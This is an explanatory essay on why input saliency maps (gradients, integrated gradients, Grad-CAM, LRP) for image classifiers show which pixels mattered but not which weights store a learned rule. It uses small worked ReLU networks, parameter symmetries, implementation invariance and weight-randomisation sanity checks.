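# Why input saliency maps do not show where a network stores its knowledge

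## Which pixels mattered and which weights are responsible

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image for its part in one decision by an image classifier. The scores form an array the same size as the image, which software usually displays as a heatmap laid over the picture. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for it, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map. Attribution is the general task of dividing a network's output among the parts of its input, and for images the result is usually a saliency map.

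A classifier stores what it has learned in its weights, which training fixes and which stay the same for every image. Anyone who wants to correct a network's mistake will eventually have to change weights. A saliency map scores pixels, but people can easily mistake it for a map of the weights, because when it highlights the snow behind a dog, it seems to show where the network stores its rule about snow.

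### Inside a convolutional classifier

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels wide, three high and three colour channels deep, which makes 27 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and repeats this at every position. The results form a feature map. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A unit's final value for a particular image is its activation. The second layer's filters work on the first layer's feature maps in the same way, and so on through the later layers.

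*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed its saliency maps on a network with five such layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others. Fully connected layers came next, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The last had 1,000 outputs, one for each object class. These outputs are the class scores, or logits, which a final step called the softmax converts into probabilities. Saliency methods usually start from the raw score, since the probability of "wolf" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

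Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole computation in one line:

$$f(x) = W^m\phi\big(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^m$$

Here $x$ is the image, $W^l$ and $b^l$ are the weights and biases of layer $l$, and $\phi$ is the ReLU or a similar function. Convolution fits the formula because it can be written as a matrix multiplication, with the image's patches arranged as the columns of a matrix.

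Training sets the $W$s and $b$s. For each labelled image, the training program computes a loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers to compute the weight gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times (Simonyan and colleagues had 1.2 million training images). After training, the weights stay fixed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the parameter settings "encode what the model has learned from the data".

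Backpropagation can also continue past the first layer to the pixels. With the weights fixed, this gives the input gradient, the rate at which a class score changes as each pixel changes. So the same function has two derivatives, one with respect to $W$ and one with respect to $x$, and nearly every saliency map comes from some version of the derivative with respect to $x$.

### Six ways of scoring pixels

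The **input gradient** is the plainest saliency map. For class $c$ with score $S_c$, Simonyan and colleagues take the size of the derivative at each pixel, and for a colour image they keep the largest of the three channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{h}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij,h}}\right|$$

where $h$ runs over the colour channels. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would move the score a lot. They motivate the method with a linear classifier, $S_c = w_c^{T}I + b_c$, in which every pixel has a weight of its own. The derivative there is simply $w_c$, so the map (before anyone takes absolute values) really is a picture of the weights. This may be part of why people misread maps of deeper networks. Once there are several layers with ReLUs between them, the derivative at a pixel mixes together weights from every layer, and the mixture depends on which ReLUs the particular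 image happens to switch on.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each pixel's value by its derivative:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

**Integrated gradients** deals with a gap in both of these. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 during the first half and is flat for the second. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and the input gets no credit for a change it plainly caused. Their remedy is to pick a baseline $x'$, typically a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

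$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

**Guided backpropagation** alters the backward pass itself. The ordinary gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU only where the forward value was positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) adds a second condition, that the signal coming back must be positive too:

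$$R^{l}_i = \mathbf{1}[z^l_i>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}_i>0]\;R^{l+1}_i$$

with $z$ the value entering the ReLU and $R$ the signal on its way down. The pictures come out much cleaner, but the result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes. The older DeconvNet method applies only the second condition.

**Grad-CAM** stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each map, and use the averages to combine the maps:

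$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the VGG network, this gives a coarse 14-by-14 grid, which software enlarges to cover the image. Multiplying the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which has finer detail.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, starts with the output value and hands it down the network in shares. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, then under the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, each unit $i$ feeding it receives

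$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight between the two. A unit with relevance 6 and two inputs that contribute 2 and 1 would pass down 4 and 2. The total stays constant from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule breaks down when the denominator is zero, and LRP has since grown a family of variants. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses three of them in a single network, including a rule for the middle layers that gives extra credit to positive weights.

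SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT are also common in the literature. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of one image, and DeepLIFT passes back the differences between each unit's activation on the image and its activation on a reference input.

### A husky, a wolf and two questions

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports a small experiment on a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course then looked at its predictions, and 12 of them mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they had seen explanations of the same predictions, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier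 fell from 10 to 3.

The explanations came from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image. Like a saliency map, LIME shows which parts of the image drove the decision, though it isn't a gradient method. For a husky on snow, it highlights the snow.

The explanations do not show which weights would have to change for the classifier to stop treating snow as a sign of a wolf. In this experiment, we can answer that from how the classifier was built. The experimenters took an early layer of Google's Inception network, which others had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression (a single layer of weights) on its activations. Only the logistic regression changed, so whatever the classifier learned from the 20 photographs must lie there. If the experimenters had trained every layer on those photographs, the explanation could have marked the same snow, and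 nobody could have told from it which layer to change.

A saliency map also applies to only one image. Bach and colleagues set out to find pixel contributions "separately for each image", so a second photograph of a husky, with snow above it instead of below, gets a new map. The network processes both photographs with the same weights. Convolution shows this clearly because a filter applies the same few weights at every position. If the snow moves from left to right, the bright patch in the map moves with it, while the filters that respond to snow stay in the same place in the network.

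Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that a gradient map has the same dimensions as the input. One of the networks in *Striving for Simplicity* takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and has well over a million weights. A map for that network has only 1,024 entries, so it can't give a separate score for each weight, however good it is.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) draw this distinction in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They use "attribution" only for dividing a single prediction among the input's features, and "interpretability" for a property of the model, namely how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure. The owner of the snow classifier needs interpretability in this sense, because they want to modify its behaviour. Levin, Shu and colleagues look for the parameters, rather than the inputs, responsible for a wrong decision,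 and check their candidates by intervening on them.

That kind of check suggests a usable meaning for "store", which is otherwise a rather vague word. **Weights store a judgement to the extent that changing them changes that judgement across images and leaves the network's other judgements alone.** An edit that changes the label of one husky photograph from "wolf" to "husky", but does nothing for the next snowy husky, has not changed the rule about snow. Lowering the bias of the "wolf" score would correct many snowy huskies, but it would also make the network miss some real wolves standing on grass, so the bias is a poor candidate too. A good candidate would be a set of weights whose change stops snow from counting towards "wolf" across many photographs, while tabby cats and snowploughs are classified as before.

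Weights can meet this definition to a greater or lesser degree, and a network may have no small set of weights that meets it. When Adebayo and colleagues write that parameters encode what a model has learned, they mean the parameters taken together. A judgement might be spread across so many weights, or share its weights with so many other judgements, that no edit passes both halves of the test. Finding out whether this is true of a given network takes experiments.

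### Words that invite the confusion

In the title "Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization", localization means finding an object in a picture, not a place in the network. Selvaraju and colleagues test it by keeping the parts of a map above 15 per cent of its maximum, drawing a box around the largest connected region and comparing that box with those of the ImageNet localization challenge. On the network VGG-16, their top-choice error was 56.5 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for input gradients. The paper also calls the averages $\alpha_k^c$ "neuron importance weights", but the method generally computes them anew for each image. They coincide with weights fixed by training only in one special architecture, where averaged feature maps feed directly into the class scores.

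"Responsible" is also used in two ways. Sundararajan and colleagues call pixels responsible for a label, and Levin and colleagues call parameters responsible for an error.

Saliency maps are also promoted as tools for debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that their method has an "ability to debug networks", the subtitle of *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* offers explanation methods to "Debug and Improve Deep Models", and the documentation of OpenVINO, a software toolkit, recommends saliency maps to "evaluate and debug model reasoning". A programmer who debugs ordinary software expects to end up at a particular line of code. A saliency map is more like a good bug report, because it shows which part of the input triggered the fault. Adebayo and colleagues consider a map useful for debugging only if it is sensitive to the network's parameters, and they found that some popular maps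 hardly change when random numbers replace the weights.

Press texts go further. One carried by the German science news service idw describes LRP as identifying the information that flows "at each node of the network", and Fraunhofer's *watching computers think* describes a method that lets people "watch a neural network think". Such wording can lead readers to mistake a map of the image for a map of the network. The phrase about nodes is partly right, because LRP does compute a relevance for every unit on its way down to the pixels. But that relevance is a share of one output for one image. It depends on the unit's activation as much as on its weights, and a unit with a high share for the husky image may be just as active when the network classifies a snowplough. Bau Lab's course page *Salience Maps* also warns that, in an early experiment that covered patches of an image one at a time,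 the responses of individual neurons seemed unrelated to where the network's output was sensitive. That observation comes from inspecting a few example images by eye, so it is weak evidence on its own.

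## Why networks with different weights can have the same saliency map

Even a saliency map that scored every pixel perfectly would leave open where a network keeps its knowledge, because networks with quite different weights can have the same map. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many saliency methods depend only on the function from image to class score. If two networks give every image the same scores, these methods give them the same maps.
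2. Many settings of the weights compute the same function.
3. These settings can keep a given piece of knowledge in different places, in the sense that different weights have to change to remove it.
4. So a map from one of these methods cannot show where a network keeps that piece of knowledge.

The claim about different places is the one a sceptic should press, and networks small enough to check by hand show why.

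### Three small networks

Network A takes an "image" of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has two hidden units and two class scores:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad S_1=3h_1+h_2,\quad S_2=h_1$$

Network B has the same layout with different weights:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad S_1=h_1+h_2,\quad S_2=\tfrac{1}{3}h_1$$

The two networks give the same scores for every input. At $x=(2,1)$, both give class 1 a score of 7 and class 2 a score of 2. The input gradient of the class 1 score is $(3,1)$ in both. Gradient times input gives $(6,1)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives $(6,1)$, since the gradient is $(3,1)$ everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input.

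Now suppose that someone thinks class 1 relies too heavily on $x_1$, finds the weight of 3, and resets it to 1.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the weight 3 | from $h_1$ to class 1 | from $x_1$ to $h_1$ |
| Class 1 score, before and after | 7, then 3 | 7, then 3 |
| Class 2 score, before and after | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2/3 |

In A, the edit changes only the class 1 score, as intended. In B, it also cuts the class 2 score to a third, because class 2 uses $h_1$ too. Suppose $x_1$ represents snow, class 1 is "wolf" and class 2 is "snowplough". Editing B would then correct the wolf predictions but make the snowplough predictions worse. The two networks have the same saliency map, even though the weight is in a different place in each and editing it has different side effects.

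B also has a clean edit. Reducing the $h_1$-to-class-1 weight from 1 to 1/3 lowers class 1 to 3 and leaves class 2 at 2. The weight of 3 is on different connections in A and B, but the connection to edit is the same in both. This makes them a rather weak example of knowledge stored in different places, though they do show that neither the saliency map nor the size of a weight identifies the right connection to change.

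Network C is a better example. It gives each class its own copy of the first hidden unit:

$$h_{1a}=h_{1b}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad S_1=3h_{1a}+h_2,\quad S_2=h_{1b}$$

C also computes the same function, so its three maps are again $(3,1)$, $(6,1)$ and $(6,1)$. But in C, the weight from $x_1$ to $h_{1a}$ is a good place to edit, because lowering it from 1 to 1/3 reduces class 1 to 3 and leaves class 2 at 2. The corresponding change in A, to the weight from $x_1$ to $h_1$, reduces class 1 to 3 and class 2 to 2/3. So C, unlike A, stores the class 1 rule about $x_1$ partly in its first layer. Deleting units shows the same difference. Deleting $h_{1a}$ from C removes only the effect of $x_1$ on class 1, while deleting $h_1$ from A removes the effect of $x_1$ on both classes.

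### Changing the weights without changing the function

The step from A to B works for any ReLU unit. For every positive number $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

so we can multiply all the weights entering a unit (and its bias) by $\alpha$, divide all the weights leaving it by $\alpha$, and the network's output stays the same. In a convolutional network this applies to whole filters: multiply a filter's weights and bias by $\alpha$, and divide the weights that the next layer applies to its feature map.

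We can also reorder the units of a layer, as long as their outgoing weights move with them. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d$ independent scale factors and $d!$ orderings for a layer with $d$ hidden units. A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ orderings. Because units can be reordered, "filter 17" in one network need not correspond to "filter 17" in another. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) points out that networks trained on the same data from different random starts have similar functions but weights that lie far apart, and that reordering may account for some of this distance.

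Adjacent layers with no ReLU between them allow much more. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work with such pairs, where the output is $W^2W^1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W^2W^1=(W^2Q^{-1})(QW^1)$$

For example, the first of two layers might do nothing ($W^1$ is the identity matrix) while the second holds an invertible matrix $P$ learned in training. Choosing $Q=P$ moves $P$ into the first layer and leaves the identity in the second. We can also multiply the two matrices to get a single layer, and then we can no longer say which of the two held the knowledge.

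Network C comes from A by a different operation, duplication. Braun and colleagues duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, whereas in C one copy keeps the whole connection to class 1 and the other keeps the whole connection to class 2. Braun and colleagues also insert idle units, which have arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) adds other cases for networks with one hidden layer, such as groups of units whose contributions to the output cancel.

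Rewriting a network's weights in this way, without changing its function, can help it tolerate rounding. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) rescale the channels of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, before rounding its weights to 8-bit integers. If one channel's weights run from −128 to 128 and another's in the same layer run from −0.5 to 0.5, rounding both on the same grid turns every weight in the second channel into zero. They cite an earlier measurement in which rounding reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy on the ImageNet photographs from 70.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Rescaling brings the channels' ranges closer together without changing the output of the unrounded network. Combined with the rest of their method, which also adjusts the biases, it keeps accuracy close to the original even at 6 bits. Rescaling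 accounts for only part of this improvement, and it helps only because networks with the same function can respond differently to the same disturbance of their weights.

Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from eight random sets of weights. They then rewrote the trained networks by rescaling units, duplicating units or adding idle ones. When they added random noise to the weights, the rewritten networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated units lost accuracy more slowly than the other rewritten ones, because noise on several copies partly averages out.

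### Do trained networks differ in this way?

Adding noise to the weights or rounding them changes them all at once, so it doesn't show that a particular rule is stored in a different place. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) changed individual weights in two networks, neither of which was made by rewriting the other.

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel's coordinates produces an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. For the second, the researchers took the same architecture, started from new random weights, and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to copy the skull. In the bred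 network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the face stays in order. Changing a single weight in the trained copy distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to any facial feature. The bred network also forms symmetrical patterns in its early layers, whereas the copy seems to have none until its last layer.

If clean edits are the test, the bred network has a place for the height of the mouth, and the copy has nothing comparable. The evidence is limited because these networks are tiny picture generators rather than classifiers, most of their units use functions other than ReLU (though ReLU-only copies showed the same disorder), and "meaningless" is a judgement by eye. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they printed but also published the rest. This is still the best demonstration here that two searches can produce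 the same behaviour with differently organised weights.

One objection is that training favours some equivalent networks over others, since it often penalises large weights. Theiss and colleagues show that such a preference can restrict the pattern of similarities between a network's hidden activations for different inputs. Without any preference among the weights, networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns, and the range of possible patterns grows as the hidden layer gets wider. If we instead take the weights with the smallest sum of squares, only one pattern remains under certain conditions.

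In the worked example, sharing the first hidden unit between the classes, as A and B do, brings the sum of squared weights down to about 8.3 with the best choice of scale. Giving each class its own unit, as C does, never gets it below 10. Somebody who knew that training had reached the minimum could therefore rule out C, but they would know this from the training procedure, not from the saliency map. The result also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and training may stop well short of the minimum.

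A further objection is that a network's weights can sometimes be recovered from its behaviour. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which a network's function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* proves that, for some architectures, a non-negligible share of weight settings has no other symmetries. Rescaling doesn't move the right connection to edit, and reordering only renames it, so the function of such a network does determine where its knowledge is, given the architecture. I think the objection is correct for these networks, so the argument cannot claim that function never determines location.

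But a saliency map reflects only part of the function: the scores near one image, or along a line that leads to it. Removing the ReLU from $h_1$ in network A changes the scores for every negative $x_1$, yet the maps at $(2,1)$ stay the same. Besides, the owner of a network already has its weights and doesn't need to recover them. The owner needs to know which weights to change, and the maps of A and C give the same information about that.

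### The input gradient as a product of layers

The equality of these maps follows from how backpropagation computes them. Write $h^l$ for the activations of layer $l$, with $h^0=x$, so that $h^l=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^lh^{l-1}+b^l)$. A small change in $h^{l-1}$ reaches the ReLU multiplied by $W^l$. The ReLU lets it through where the unit is active and blocks it elsewhere. We can express this with a diagonal matrix $M^l$ that has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, so the derivative of the layer is $M^lW^l$. The last layer has no ReLU. By the chain rule, the input gradient for class $c$, written as a row, is

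$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}=e_c^{T}\,W^m\,M^{m-1}W^{m-1}\cdots M^2W^2\,M^1W^1$$

where $e_c^T$ picks out the row for class $c$. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, give the same formula in transposed form. They add that it extends to residual networks, in which a block adds its input to its output: such a block contributes the factor $I+G$, where $I$ is the identity and $G$ the derivative of the block's own computation.

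At $x=(2,1)$ all the hidden units are active, so we can leave out the $M$s. For class 1, the three networks give

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A}
=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}
=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{C}
=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

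The gradient multiplies the layers' weights together, and the product does not show how much each layer contributed. If two weights multiply to 3, they could be 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. Far more information is lost in a deep network, where the gradient at one pixel is a sum over every route from that pixel to the class score through active units, and each route contributes the product of all the weights along it. A value of 0.8 at a pixel could come from one strong route or from thousands of weak ones that partly cancel.

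None of the later steps in making a map brings this information back. Taking absolute values and keeping the largest colour channel removes a little more. Gradient times input brings in only the pixel values, and integrated gradients averages many such products for different images along a line. (Weight gradients do differ between A and B, because they keep a separate value for each weight.)

### Implementation invariance

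Sundararajan and colleagues turned this property of gradients into a requirement. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however differently the networks work inside. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for any two functionally equivalent networks. In symbols, with $a_i(x;f)$ for the attribution to input $i$ when network $f$ processes $x$:

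$$f(x)=g(x)\ \text{for all } x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a_i(x;f)=a_i(x;g)\ \text{for all } i \text{ and } x$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argues that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, because the definition of attribution doesn't mention how a network is built. A network with more degrees of freedom than it needs may reach the same function through two sets of weights, and training may end at either one, depending on where it started. The paper considers it undesirable for attributions to differ for such a reason. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends this axiom in similar terms. It notes that the axiom rules out a method that looks for interactions between inputs by inspecting a network's first layer, since two networks with the same function may have very different first layers.

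Giving the same saliency map to networks that compute the same function seems right to me for explaining a decision. A doctor who asks which part of a retinal photograph led to a diagnosis shouldn't get a different answer because the engineers merged two layers. But the "unimportant aspects of the models" that Sundararajan and colleagues describe include how the computation is divided among the weights, which someone has to find out in order to edit the network.

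Many familiar methods satisfy implementation invariance, including the input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. LIME, the method behind the husky and wolf explanations, also satisfies it because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. It is also hard to give up the axiom while keeping the others that usually accompany it. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that only methods that accumulate gradients along paths from a baseline to the input always satisfy four axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, giving no credit to an input the function ignores, and respecting weighted sums of networks. Sarpong and Commey still use implementation invariance to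 compare attribution methods in their 2026 survey, and they hold that which of two differing explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

Adebayo and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. Every explanation method is insensitive to some changes in the network or the data, and a method is unsuitable for any task that depends on one of those changes. Finding the weights to edit depends on the difference between A and C, so any method that satisfies implementation invariance is unsuitable for it. This is consistent with the finding that gradient maps change when random numbers replace the weights, because random weights also change the function.

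### Methods that are not invariant

This argument might seem not to apply to LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, because they can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. LRP and DeepLIFT break the axiom of implementation invariance, and Grad-CAM depends on the feature maps of a chosen layer, which such networks need not share.

LRP and Grad-CAM can also give the same map for networks with different weights. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, as Sixt and colleagues explain, so it returns $(6,1)$ for A, B and C. Even with biases, rescaling a unit doesn't change LRP's shares, because the unit's activation grows by a factor of $\alpha$ and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. Rescaling a filter in the layer chosen for Grad-CAM also leaves the result unchanged, because the filter's feature map grows by a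 factor of $\alpha$ and its average gradient shrinks by the same factor.

Other rewritings do change the maps. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that are equivalent for all inputs:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x=(3,1)$ both networks output 1. Integrated gradients from zero gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ for both. DeepLIFT, with zero as its reference input, gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2,-1)$ for $g$, so its result depends on where the network subtracts the 1. But DeepLIFT still gives only one number each for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a reader couldn't tell from $(2,-1)$ alone that the network subtracts the 1 in its first layer.

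*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) arranges several photographs in a grid and connects a VGG19 classifier's output to only one of them, so the others cannot affect the score. The paper then inserts an extra linear layer. Most of its units pass the original signal along. Two more units add up the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, and their contributions cancel in the next layer. The network therefore computes the same function. But the version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that follows only positive contributions assigns most of the relevance to the unit with the plus sign, so nearly all of the final map falls on photographs that have no influence on the score.

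That map depends on the weights, and someone who knew about the extra layer could explain it. A viewer who didn't know about the layer would draw a false conclusion about the pixels and learn nothing about the two added units. Maps can therefore also change greatly while a network's predictions hardly change, which is the converse of the main argument.

A saliency map depends on a network's weights but doesn't identify them. Grad-CAM adds up its feature maps over all the filters, so its result has a value for each region of the image but none for individual filters. LRP does calculate values for single units at an intermediate step. For class 1 at $(2,1)$, it assigns 6 to $h_1$ in network A, and 6 to $h_{1a}$ and 0 to $h_{1b}$ in network C. For class 2, it assigns 2 to $h_1$ in A, and 0 to $h_{1a}$ and 2 to $h_{1b}$ in C. These values show that the classes share a unit in A and have separate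 units in C. LRP then adds the values together at the pixels, one layer further down, so the final map doesn't show this difference.

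## What happens to saliency maps when the weights are randomised

Rewriting network A as B or C preserves its function. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers destroys that function and everything else the network learned, so its predictions become guesses. A map that reflects something the network learned should then look very different. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 and reported no difference for two popular methods.

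The weight randomisation test is based on randomisation tests in statistics, which compare a real experiment with one that the researcher has deliberately scrambled. If a method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't depend on what the network learned in training, so it can't help explain why the network makes a particular mistake.

### Three ways of scrambling a network

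**Cascading randomisation** replaces a network's learned weights with random ones block by block, from the class scores down towards the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues applied it mainly to Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier whose five best guesses include the right label for 93.9 per cent of test images. They divided the network into 17 blocks and randomised the top block, then the block below it as well, and so on. Each step replaced all of a block's filter weights and biases, together with the values that its batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations) had acquired in training. After the first step the network still had all its learned features but could no longer turn them into sensible class scores, and after the seventeenth nothing learned was left. At every step they recomputed the saliency map for the same image and compared it with the original map.

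They repeated the procedure on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

**Independent randomisation** randomises the weights of one layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others. The aim was to find out how much a map depends on the higher and lower layers. This version of the test comes closest to a claim about location.

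**Data randomisation** scrambles the training labels instead of the weights. The experimenters shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled a 7, and trained the small networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising individual images, and on new images these networks did no better than chance. Training set all their weights, so the weights aren't random, but they contain nothing about what a 3 looks like in general. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example, saying that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after someone has assigned the diagnoses at random, it never explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

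This last test is harder to interpret than the other two. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image could also help it memorise the image, so some similarity between the two maps would be legitimate.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

The experimenters scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1, then compared the maps using four measures of similarity. For some saliency methods, the conclusion depends on the measure used.

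The first two are rank correlations. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each pixel's score with its position in the order from lowest to highest, and then measures how well the two orders agree. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once on the raw scores and once on their absolute values. Suppose four pixels score $(4,-3,2,-1)$ in the trained network and $(-4,3,-2,1)$ in the randomised one. The correlation of the raw scores is −1, because every pixel that counted for the class now counts against it, and vice versa. The correlation of the absolute values is 1. If a random half of the pixels in a large map changed sign, the correlation of the absolute values would still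 be 1, but that of the raw scores would be about 0.

The other two measures come from image processing. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, slides a small window over both maps (here 5 pixels wide) and compares their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$ inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2+c_1)(2\sigma_{12}+c_2)}{(\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1)(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2)}$$

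The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and counts the directions of brightness changes within each cell. The similarity is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of counts, so it is high when both maps have contours running the same way in the same places. The experimenters used SSIM and HOG only on the ImageNet maps because digits on a black background have a rather artificial structure.

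To find out what unrelated maps would score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero. The highest score in any comparison involving noise was a HOG correlation of 0.078, between two maps of uniform noise. So a similarity of 0.4 is far higher than chance would produce between unstructured maps, but we can't tell from this calibration what two unrelated pictures with contours would score.

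### Results by method

| Method | Weights randomised from the top down | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, signed correlation falls to about zero | Signs change, digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change reported | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
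| Guided Grad-CAM | No change reported | No separate verdict |

Adebayo and colleagues judged that the input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test and that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed it. They had no fixed cut-off, so they based these verdicts on the pictures and the curves together. But Grad-CAM's SSIM curve lies at the top of the chart, next to those of the two methods that failed, so the judgement that Grad-CAM is sensitive to the weights can't have come from that measure.

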